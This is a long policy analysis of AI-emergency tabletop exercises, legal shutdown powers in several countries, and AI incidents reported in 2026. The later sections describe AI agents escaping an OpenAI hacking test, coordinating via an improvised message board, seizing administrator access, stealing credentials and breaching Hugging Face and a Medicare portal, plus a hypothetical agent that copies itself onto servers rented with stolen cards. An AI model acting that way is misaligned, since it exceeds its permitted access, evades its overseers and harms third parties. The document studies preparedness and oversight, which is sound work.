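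Regulation usually came late. Government teams were still dealing with misinformation and privacy while companies were pursuing far more powerful systems. Again, the designers intended companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early. But government teams sometimes took strong action on safety at the start and then moved on to other goals. The described rules don't seem to require this, so it may be a real tendency of the players, and it would be dangerous in a government.

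Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one chose not to. This can happen even if more than four in five parties keep their word. If each of four parties independently has a 16% chance of cheating, about half of all agreements will include a cheat. The secret question might also have given some players the idea of cheating. The result is still bad for treaties on a technology this dangerous, because one cheat could be enough to defeat them.

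Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and making international agreements with rigorous verification. This is sensible advice, but the game can't provide much evidence that verification works, because its rules assume it does. Facilitators told players that defecting would be harder if the parties had put more effort into verification.

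The facilitators acknowledge that their records are weak. They completed a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, though for about a quarter of games they could also consult a report written for the client. Each listed observations separately before a fourth author led a session to combine them, which is better than writing down what everyone remembers. But all three had helped design the game, and they regularly exchanged lessons between sessions. Phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few games" are therefore mostly impressions, and the facilitators' agreement on them is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

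### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. It was produced by the AI Futures Project, which is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. By the middle of 2026, China has started to nationalise its AI research, its spies are planning to steal OpenBrain's model, and some Chinese officials are considering a blockade or invasion of Taiwan.

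All of these events also recur in Intelligence Rising, where Taiwan often came up but rarely decided the game. The agreement might mean the events are likely, but it might also mean that people who think a lot about AI races tend to imagine the same race, whether they are forecasting or playing a game.

AI 2027 draws on extrapolated trends, expert advice and experience at OpenAI as well as the exercises, so it's hard to isolate what the players contributed. Its authors first wrote the ending in which the race continues, then a more hopeful one in which it slows down. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and they don't offer the scenario as a recommendation.

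In free-play games based on the forecast, whoever plays the AIs can pretend to be safe until the other players are convinced, whereas in Intelligence Rising a dice roll determines safety. Earlier games helped produce the forecast, so if players in the free-play games also end up racing, that does not independently confirm it.

### Does it matter who plays?

Players raced and attacked each other in Intelligence Rising, whereas in RAND's games they mostly argued about how to respond and asked for better information. The format probably explains much of this difference. RAND's players advise a President and never meet the opponent, while players in Intelligence Rising sit across the table from their rivals and have victory conditions to meet. They also face few consequences for attacking in the closing minutes, because the game is about to end.

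The players' beliefs also matter. In Two Moonshots, people holding the same post could recommend opposite policies towards China because one worried more about AI itself. If RAND had invited only China specialists or only AI safety researchers, it would probably have received more uniform advice. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators noticed that races more often led to last-minute negotiations when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders in ways the facilitators considered more realistic, though these talks usually failed.

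Most of the people who played China seem to have been from outside the country. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere and eight entirely online. None of the named locations was in China. So when a Chinese company in the game did what Beijing wanted without being asked, this was mainly evidence of how people elsewhere think Chinese companies behave.

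Players' roles also limit what they can do. The European officials who faced FlowGPT couldn't have nationalised its developer because they didn't govern the state behind it. An American cabinet in the same position would have export controls and military options that a Dutch cabinet lacks.

There seems to be no published count comparing what different kinds of people chose when they played the same scenario. RAND is in a good position to produce one, since it runs its games for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. It could start by asking players at the end of each Two Moonshots session to choose between accelerating American development and seeking an agreement with China, and recording their jobs beside their answers.

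### Who chooses the scenarios and the players?

A sceptic might say these exercises are rigged, perhaps unintentionally. People who expect AI to advance quickly write scenarios in which it does, invite players who already take the subject seriously, and then report that the players want the government to prepare for fast progress.

The record of who played Intelligence Rising supports the complaint about players. The facilitators recruited groups by word of mouth, and all five conference games were held at effective altruism gatherings. Many people in that movement work on AI risk.

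| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 5 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. The list has no category for governments. RAND recruits more officials but, as with Robot Insurgency, may favour those who have already shown an interest in AI. The group of organisers is also small. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, founded the Center for AI Policy, which ran the exercise on false emergency calls.

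Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that expert players make the actions and stories more realistic. This is fair for the technology, since a player who knows how companies train models will make better guesses about what a company could do next. But the game also covers what governments would do, and knowing about AI doesn't help a player judge how quickly a cabinet could nationalise Microsoft. The researchers admit that their own biases and narrow recruitment limit both the game and their analysis.

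Girven of RAND says the goal of the scenarios is "not prediction but preparedness", and a government can sensibly prepare for something it doesn't expect. A fire brigade doesn't need to believe that a particular building will burn, but it does need to know roughly how common fires are to decide how many engines to buy. If officials use the games to decide how much to spend on AI emergencies and how much on floods, they also need estimates of how likely each is, which the games don't provide.

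The AI Futures Project can't use the same defence, because its stated goal is predictive accuracy. It replies that it has made concrete predictions that people can check, and it planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It also notes that Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in August 2021 that correctly anticipated restrictions on exporting AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, although it got many other things wrong. This record is a good reason to take his views on technical trends seriously, but it is weaker support for the project's predictions about how presidents and generals would behave, which is what the exercises are supposed to help with.

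The authors thought the dates in their story were probably too early. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later. A reader who took the story's timetable as their central forecast would be more worried about the next year than the authors were.

Shamir and colleagues based their European scenario on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so they weren't relying only on their own forecast. Other organisers could easily do the same. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because someone still has to turn a report about many possible risks into a single week-long crisis for a cabinet.

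The players' disagreements are also some evidence against the complaint that RAND chose them for their opinions. If it had, they would probably not have split over whether AI is a game changer for biological weapons or whether to race China. But the scenarios had already given them an AI-generated virus or a company claiming to have AGI, so a player who rejected the premise had no useful way to take part in the two-hour game.

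How much the bias matters depends on the recommendation. Biological surveillance would be useful even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, and a government that can check a company's claims could also use that ability to discover that progress is slow. But the advice to bypass normal procedures in a race to AGI makes sense only if there is very little time, as the scenario assumed.

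## Are the gaps in authority and coordination that players report real?

When players report that nobody has the power to act, they may be right, or they may not know the law. For example, an analyst playing the Attorney General may not know whether the President can shut down a data centre.

Comparing five of the reported gaps with the law as it stood in late November 2026 partly tests whether they are real. A reported gap may be a missing power, which only a legislature can supply. Sometimes the power exists but is untested, so nobody knows whether a court would uphold its use against an AI system. Sometimes several bodies could act and it is unclear which one leads. A government may also have all the authority it needs but lack the staff, contacts or technical means to use it, in which case a new statute would achieve very little.

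### Who may order a shutdown?

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the episode in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

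A player who claims that nobody in Washington can turn off a commercial model is therefore wrong in practice, but it's much less clear that the order was lawful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that requires one company, with immediate effect, to get a licence before exporting something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. There is also doubt about whether anything was exported. Someone in Paris who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations.

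Commerce could reply that rivals can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard essay disputes this because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner compiled software as an export of its source code, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct some of it. In January the House passed a bill extending export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that the existing law didn't clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the order after several weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, so the courts may never settle the question.

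Other statutes fit a rogue AI worse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. That could cover a Chinese group renting American servers, but probably not an American company's runaway model. The Act also exempts "informational materials", and Legion Legaltech argues that a chatbot's answers qualify.

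The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the President put defence orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities. A government lawyer might argue that allocating computing power includes denying it to a rogue agent, though there seems to be no precedent. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that Congress designed the compulsory powers for steel mills and tank factories, and last extended the Act through September 2026. A President could use it after that only if Congress had renewed it.

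The term "internet kill switch" usually refers to section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Under it, the President may close radio stations and many other devices that emit radio waves after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. He may close facilities for wire communication, which would include the internet's cables and perhaps the data centres attached to them, only after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No President has used the section against the internet. A President also couldn't safely rely on a general power to act in a crisis, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

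The source of an attack like the one in Robot Insurgency matters legally as well as diplomatically. If China was responsible, the President could use IEEPA and probably the wartime part of section 706. If the agents had escaped from a laboratory in California and done the same damage, the President might have neither power.

So the first gap is partly real. The US government has an untested power over models that a company offers to the public, but in peacetime it has no power over private data centres and wired networks unless it can persuade a judge that the machines are involved in a crime.

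Two bills would change this. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

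The Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the final text keeps the earnings test, the newest and least understood models would fall outside the law for months, because a model released in March has no earnings from the previous year. A model that a company uses only internally would never meet the test.

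Britain has broader powers on paper. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to energy, money or communications. The need must be urgent and existing law inadequate. The regulations can allow officials to requisition or destroy property, so ministers could probably use them to close a British data centre. No government has used this part of the Act, even during Covid-19. It would not let ministers shut down a model running in Virginia, though they could perhaps block British access to it.

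Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine providers that refuse. This procedure suits cases where the Commission has weeks to act, so on the first night of a crisis it would depend on the provider's cooperation or on national governments.

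China has the clearest authority of the four. Its Cybersecurity Law lets officials restrict network communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major security incident. This gap therefore probably doesn't exist in China.

### Who leads the response?

The United States has a plan that divides up the work of responding to a cyberattack, and players who think nobody has done this are unaware of it. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016 makes the Justice Department, acting through the FBI, responsible for pursuing the attacker. Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence. In a serious case, the agencies form a joint coordination group that includes the companies concerned.

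But an AI emergency may involve more than a cyberattack. The attackers in Robot Insurgency took over vehicles and killed people, and Viral Uplift began with a virus, for which the Department of Health and Human Services would normally lead. If an AI system caused both at once, each agency could follow its own plan correctly and still nobody would be responsible for the AI. The National Security Council could bring the agencies together, but it doesn't run operations.

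The order in June came from Commerce's export-control office, which has no role in the 2016 plan. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* treats the episode as a sign that the government had no agreed procedure. The two bills would add to the confusion if Congress passed both as written. One gives the emergency decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult Commerce and intelligence officials, and the other gives it to the Secretary of Commerce. A company could receive a shutdown order from one department while the other was satisfied with its safeguards.

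Wasil and colleagues proposed an AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the departments and alert the President's national security advisers. They also wanted the government to state in advance which agency is responsible for what. Assigning these responsibilities is cheaper and should come first, because a new unit without a clear mandate would just be another participant in the response.

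In Britain one department normally leads on each kind of emergency, and ministers meet in the Cabinet Office's crisis committee, COBR. This is a good system for deciding who leads, but the government has not yet made a public decision about who leads on AI agents. The Cabinet Office issued its October announcement jointly with the AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and another department, and put the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce in charge of wider work. In the EU, the Commission supervises the models, while national governments run the police, power grids and hospitals. This split follows from the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states.

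China's arrangements are more settled. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework that has assigned responsibilities for emergencies since the early 2000s. Guidelines updated in September 2025 apply its four phases, from prevention to recovery, to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, but mostly cover what companies should do. They don't make clear whether the cyberspace regulator, the police or another ministry would lead the response to an escaped AI agent.

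Players are right that it is unclear who would lead the response to an AI emergency. This gap is also the easiest to close. In 2016, a presidential directive assigned US agencies their roles in responding to cyber incidents without any new law, and another could do the same for AI.

### Must a company tell the government?

Until recently, players would have been right to say that AI developers had no specific duty to report a dangerous incident. By late 2026, whether a developer had such a duty depended on where the company was and what had happened.

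| Place | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| United States, federal (AI Kill Switch Act) | 15 days | Bill in committee |
| European Union (code of practice) | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary code, but the AI Act itself requires reports without undue delay |
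| United Kingdom | None specific to AI developers | Under consideration |
| China (cybersecurity incidents) | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure, four for most others | In force since November 2025 |

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadlines for reporting it. California has a 24-hour rule, but its definition of a reportable incident mostly requires that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has come about. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into a dozen companies without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it.

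The Kill Switch Act similarly excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach that preceded the bill began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. Companies might test less if they had to report every failure, but a better rule would depend on whether the system affected anyone outside the company, whatever the company was doing at the time.

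Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the rules on protecting essential services to large data centres and IT service providers, and the government is considering whether to use it for reports of AI incidents and near misses. The bill was with the House of Lords in October, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government's announcement put no obligation on AI developers, and warned that the reporting duty might fall only on the victims, the operators of essential services. If so, a hospital would have to report an attack, but the company that knew what had attacked it would not.

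The US federal government and Britain lack the power to make companies report, and California has only a narrow version of it. In RAND Europe's 2025 preparedness report, Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting and set up disclosure channels that protect whistleblowers. The channels are important because a law can't make a company report something its managers have chosen not to investigate. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, worried employees know about the danger but not whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, which would need money but no new power.

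### How do national, state and local bodies connect?

American states normally ask for federal help under the Stafford Act, which lets the President send money, staff and equipment after declaring an emergency or a major disaster. A declaration would not let the government give orders to companies, though players sometimes assume it would. An AI attack also could not easily count as a "major disaster", a term that covers natural catastrophes, as well as fires, floods and explosions from any cause. The President could instead declare an "emergency", which the Act defines much more broadly, but federal spending on an emergency is initially limited to $5 million. The President can exceed that limit if he judges that the need continues and reports to Congress.

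A state governor may have more direct power than the President. California's emergency law, for example, allows the governor to commandeer private property during a declared emergency, with compensation. It is also untested whether this power covers switching off a data centre that runs other people's software. A governor cannot see what is happening elsewhere, and might close a site while the FBI was watching it to trace the attacker.

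Levels of government also share information poorly. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on to the federal government but doesn't have to. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which states and counties exchanged warnings about cyberattacks. A fire chief in Fairfax County who suspected that AI was generating false calls would therefore have to rely more on personal contacts than a few years ago.

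Congress may soon change how AI developers report incidents to governments. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting and third-party audit obligations on AI developers, though a November summary from one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, describes it as preserving more protective state laws. The case for one national rule is that a company shouldn't have to file fifty different reports during an emergency. But if Congress removed state reporting requirements before a federal agency was ready to receive reports, no government would receive them.

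British local bodies coordinate more regularly. The Civil Contingencies Act requires emergency services, councils and health bodies to plan together, and they meet in Local Resilience Forums. AI developers and cloud companies have no such duties, so a forum that would know how to evacuate a hospital might not know whom to contact about the software that had disabled it.

Most of these complaints describe a missing capability. Legal routes between levels of government exist, but they lack a shared list of contacts and people who have used it. Reporting to the federal government is the exception, because a state official can lawfully withhold a report.

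### How do governments reach one another?

The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to create the kind of back channel that Robot Insurgency's players asked for. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), issued after President Xi's visit to Washington in September, records an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

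Neither government's sentence defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Calls might come every month under Triolo's version but perhaps only once in several years under Chan's.

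Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before the first crisis. Officials who had already handled ten minor notifications together would know each other's voices and could tell an unusual message from a routine one. But every call also gives a rival information about a company's failures, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

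He also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its own companies report. The White House can't promptly warn Beijing about an American agent if no federal law requires the developer to tell the White House, so closing the fifth gap depends partly on closing the third.

By 11 November the United States and China were still setting up the channel. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they were creating a direct line on which each could quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).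 Bessent later said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. There seem to be no public reports of the channel being used or of an opening date.

It may have a difficult start. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the U.S.-China relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected.

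Allies are easier to reach. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests about computer evidence. The United States, Britain and most EU countries belong to it, but China doesn't. The fifth gap is a missing capability. Closing it requires no new law, because the American and Chinese governments already have the authority to call each other. They lack agreed thresholds, trained staff and, for now, a hotline.

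### A rogue agent on rented servers in three countries

Suppose an American company's AI agent copies itself out of a test and uses stolen payment details to rent 80 servers. An American cloud company supplies 40 of them in Virginia and 25 in Frankfurt, and a Chinese company supplies 15 in Shanghai. The agent is breaking into businesses to steal more money, but it hasn't hurt anyone. Its developer notices at 09:00 on a Tuesday.

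The speeds in the table are rough estimates, except for the export-control letter, whose speed comes from the June order.

| Who acts | Under which power | What it reaches | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of its own service | The original model, but not the copies | Minutes |
| American cloud company | Its contract with the customer | 65 servers in Virginia and Frankfurt | Minutes to hours, once convinced |
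| FBI | A judge's warrant | 40 servers in Virginia | Hours to days |
| Commerce Department | Export-control letter | American companies' dealings with foreigners | Hours after someone signs it |
| Treasury Department | Sanctions under IEEPA | Payments to foreigners involved | Days, and only if there is a foreign threat |
| President | Section 706 | American wired networks, after proclaiming a state or threat of war | Unknown |
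| German police and courts | German law | 25 servers in Frankfurt | Hours to days after a request |
| Chinese authorities | Chinese law | 15 servers in Shanghai | Unknown |

The cloud company is the most useful actor, and it needs no emergency power to act because a customer who pays with a stolen card has broken the contract. A phone call from the developer could be enough. It would be harder if the agent had hijacked real customers' accounts, since the company would then have to shut down somebody's payroll system or booking site on a stranger's word. A government official who could vouch for the emergency would then be valuable, even without the power to order anything.

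If the company refused, the FBI would go to a judge. Since 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of computers in many districts when suspects have hidden the machines' locations or the damage is widespread. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete malicious code from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's e-mail software. That was about six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws in the software, which would be far too slow in this scenario, though judges can approve urgent warrants by telephone. A federal warrant doesn't cover the machines in Frankfurt, so the FBI would ask the German police for help through the Budapest Convention contact point and hope that someone there understood the request.

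The Commerce letter would achieve little in this scenario. It worked in June because Anthropic controlled access to the models and could switch them off. Here, the copies would keep running even if the developer obeyed a shutdown order at once. The Kill Switch Act would have the same weakness if it reached only the developer's own system. Stopping an escaped agent requires authority over whoever owns the machines it runs on.

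If the agent can double its servers every day, the 15 in Shanghai would grow back to 80 in under two and a half days. The US government would need to tell Beijing that the agent came from an American company and was not an attack, and which accounts to close. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either side could convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Sending the agent's technical fingerprints immediately would help, but American officials might hesitate to give China details of a leading model.

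They might not know about the escape by then. Nobody faces an imminent risk of death, so California's 24-hour reporting deadline wouldn't apply, and the 15-day one would apply only if the escape met the state's definition. The FBI could easily hear first from one of the businesses the agent had robbed.

### The risk of abusing new powers

A government that could close any data centre in an emergency could also use that power against a company it disliked. In February 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use an emergency law, the Defense Production Act, to make Anthropic give up safeguards that limited how the Pentagon could use its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026).

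The dispute over the June order is more evenly balanced. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Sacks was right, the government could hardly have waited for a hearing. But R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on which the government imposed no similar control. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House had chosen a voluntary review system ten days earlier, and asks who may issue such an order and on what evidence. CEPA notes that the order also cut off people who were using the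 models to defend networks.

These objections are mostly to unlimited discretion, and some of the critics want the government to have a proper power to act. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. But an outside assessment takes time, so it works better for the release of a new model than for an agent that is already loose. In an emergency, the protection has to come mainly after the government has acted.

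Britain's Civil Contingencies Act shows one way to limit emergency powers. Ministers must put emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as they can, and the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Under a similar American rule, the Commerce Department could still have acted on that Friday evening in June, but its order would have lapsed unless Congress approved it within a week. Emergencies declared under IEEPA continue for as long as the President renews them each year, and in practice Congress can end one only with enough votes to override a veto. A shutdown law could also require the government to publish its reasons and apply the same test to comparable models, which would have addressed R Street's complaint.

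Some of the preparatory measures carry a less obvious risk. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and companies share information about who is using large amounts of computing power. Investigators would need that information to find a rogue agent's servers quickly, and sharing it would probably do more to close the capability gap than anything else in the report. It would also give officials a standing record of which companies, universities and newspapers were running what. A narrower version could leave the records with the cloud companies and require them to answer urgent queries within an hour, with a judge reviewing each query later.

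Safeguards can also be too weak to restrain the companies. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model would make about $55 million a day, so if it thought the order was mistaken, it could pay the fine and keep defying the order while its lawyers contested it.

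## How did the real AI incidents of 2026 compare with the rehearsed ones?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to. Two of these incidents have detailed public timelines: the attack on Hugging Face in July and the breach of an Australian Medicare statistics website in June. The timelines show how long companies and officials took to notice a problem, trace it and tell each other.

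### Two timelines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran them on machines that should have had no open access to the internet. The agents got out and went to Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold solutions to their tasks.

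OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before the attack:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, which agents had set up on a server that supplied them with software, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- On Saturday 27 June, a security alert led the on-call staff to the hacking test. They found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
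- On Sunday 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had reached its data. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two because an attacker had taken them. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

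The Australian breach happened earlier but took much longer to come out. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government has said the agent reached no personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity begun after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, OpenAI e-mailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

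| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| The victim knew of a breach | By 16 July, from its own work | 11 September, from OpenAI's e-mail |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned that OpenAI's agents were involved | 21 July | 24 September |

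### Noticing that there is an emergency

Robot Insurgency opens after deadly attacks, so the players never have to work out that something is wrong. In the real cases, working that out took most of the time. Services Australia didn't detect the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

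OpenAI detected its agents' behaviour but misjudged it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, the on-call staff faced the choice in Brennen's guidebook between watching a system and stopping it, and they kept watching. This decision probably looked less reckless at the time, because the agents were taking a hacking test and signs of hacking could mean that the test was working. How bad the decision was also depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

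None of the published exercises seems to have rehearsed this difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise came closest, giving players ambiguous intelligence about a leading AI company, but those players represented governments. In July, the important choice fell to whoever was on call at OpenAI. All three alerts on the company's security systems came at a weekend, and a weekday tabletop with senior managers would not have tested the people who received them.

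The decision to restart may have mattered more than the decision not to stop. On 5 July OpenAI isolated the compromised system, as RAND's players recommended. It blocked the weakness it knew about, but agents then found another. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found key material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. Gruetzemacher's warning about restoring systems too early applied even to this one server, which OpenAI's staff thought they had made safe.

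The same day provides a rare measurement of response time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of an underlying machine. At Hugging Face, agents had gone from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A response time of five and a half hours is therefore slow against such agents, even when they are running on the responder's own computers.

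OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. That decision would make a good exercise. The company also claims that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. It made that claim knowing what the agents had done, so a fairer test would be to send on-call staff a disguised version of the 27 June alert, mixed in with ordinary ones, and count how many stop the run.

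### Tracing the attack, and relying on the company

RAND's players correctly expected attribution to be slow. The attack on Hugging Face began nine days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably behind it.

The players wanted the government to have a better way of tracing attacks. But in July, OpenAI and Hugging Face traced one themselves by comparing their evidence. Both had the same stolen credentials, and Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI's investigators had identified. The comparison worked because OpenAI had kept the files and was willing to discuss them. If the developer had been like FlowGPT's, Hugging Face might have had only half of the evidence for months.

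Australia depended on OpenAI even more heavily. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the e-mail, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

Outside investigators also depended on the company. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They state that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, apart from those they point out. But Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)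 that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

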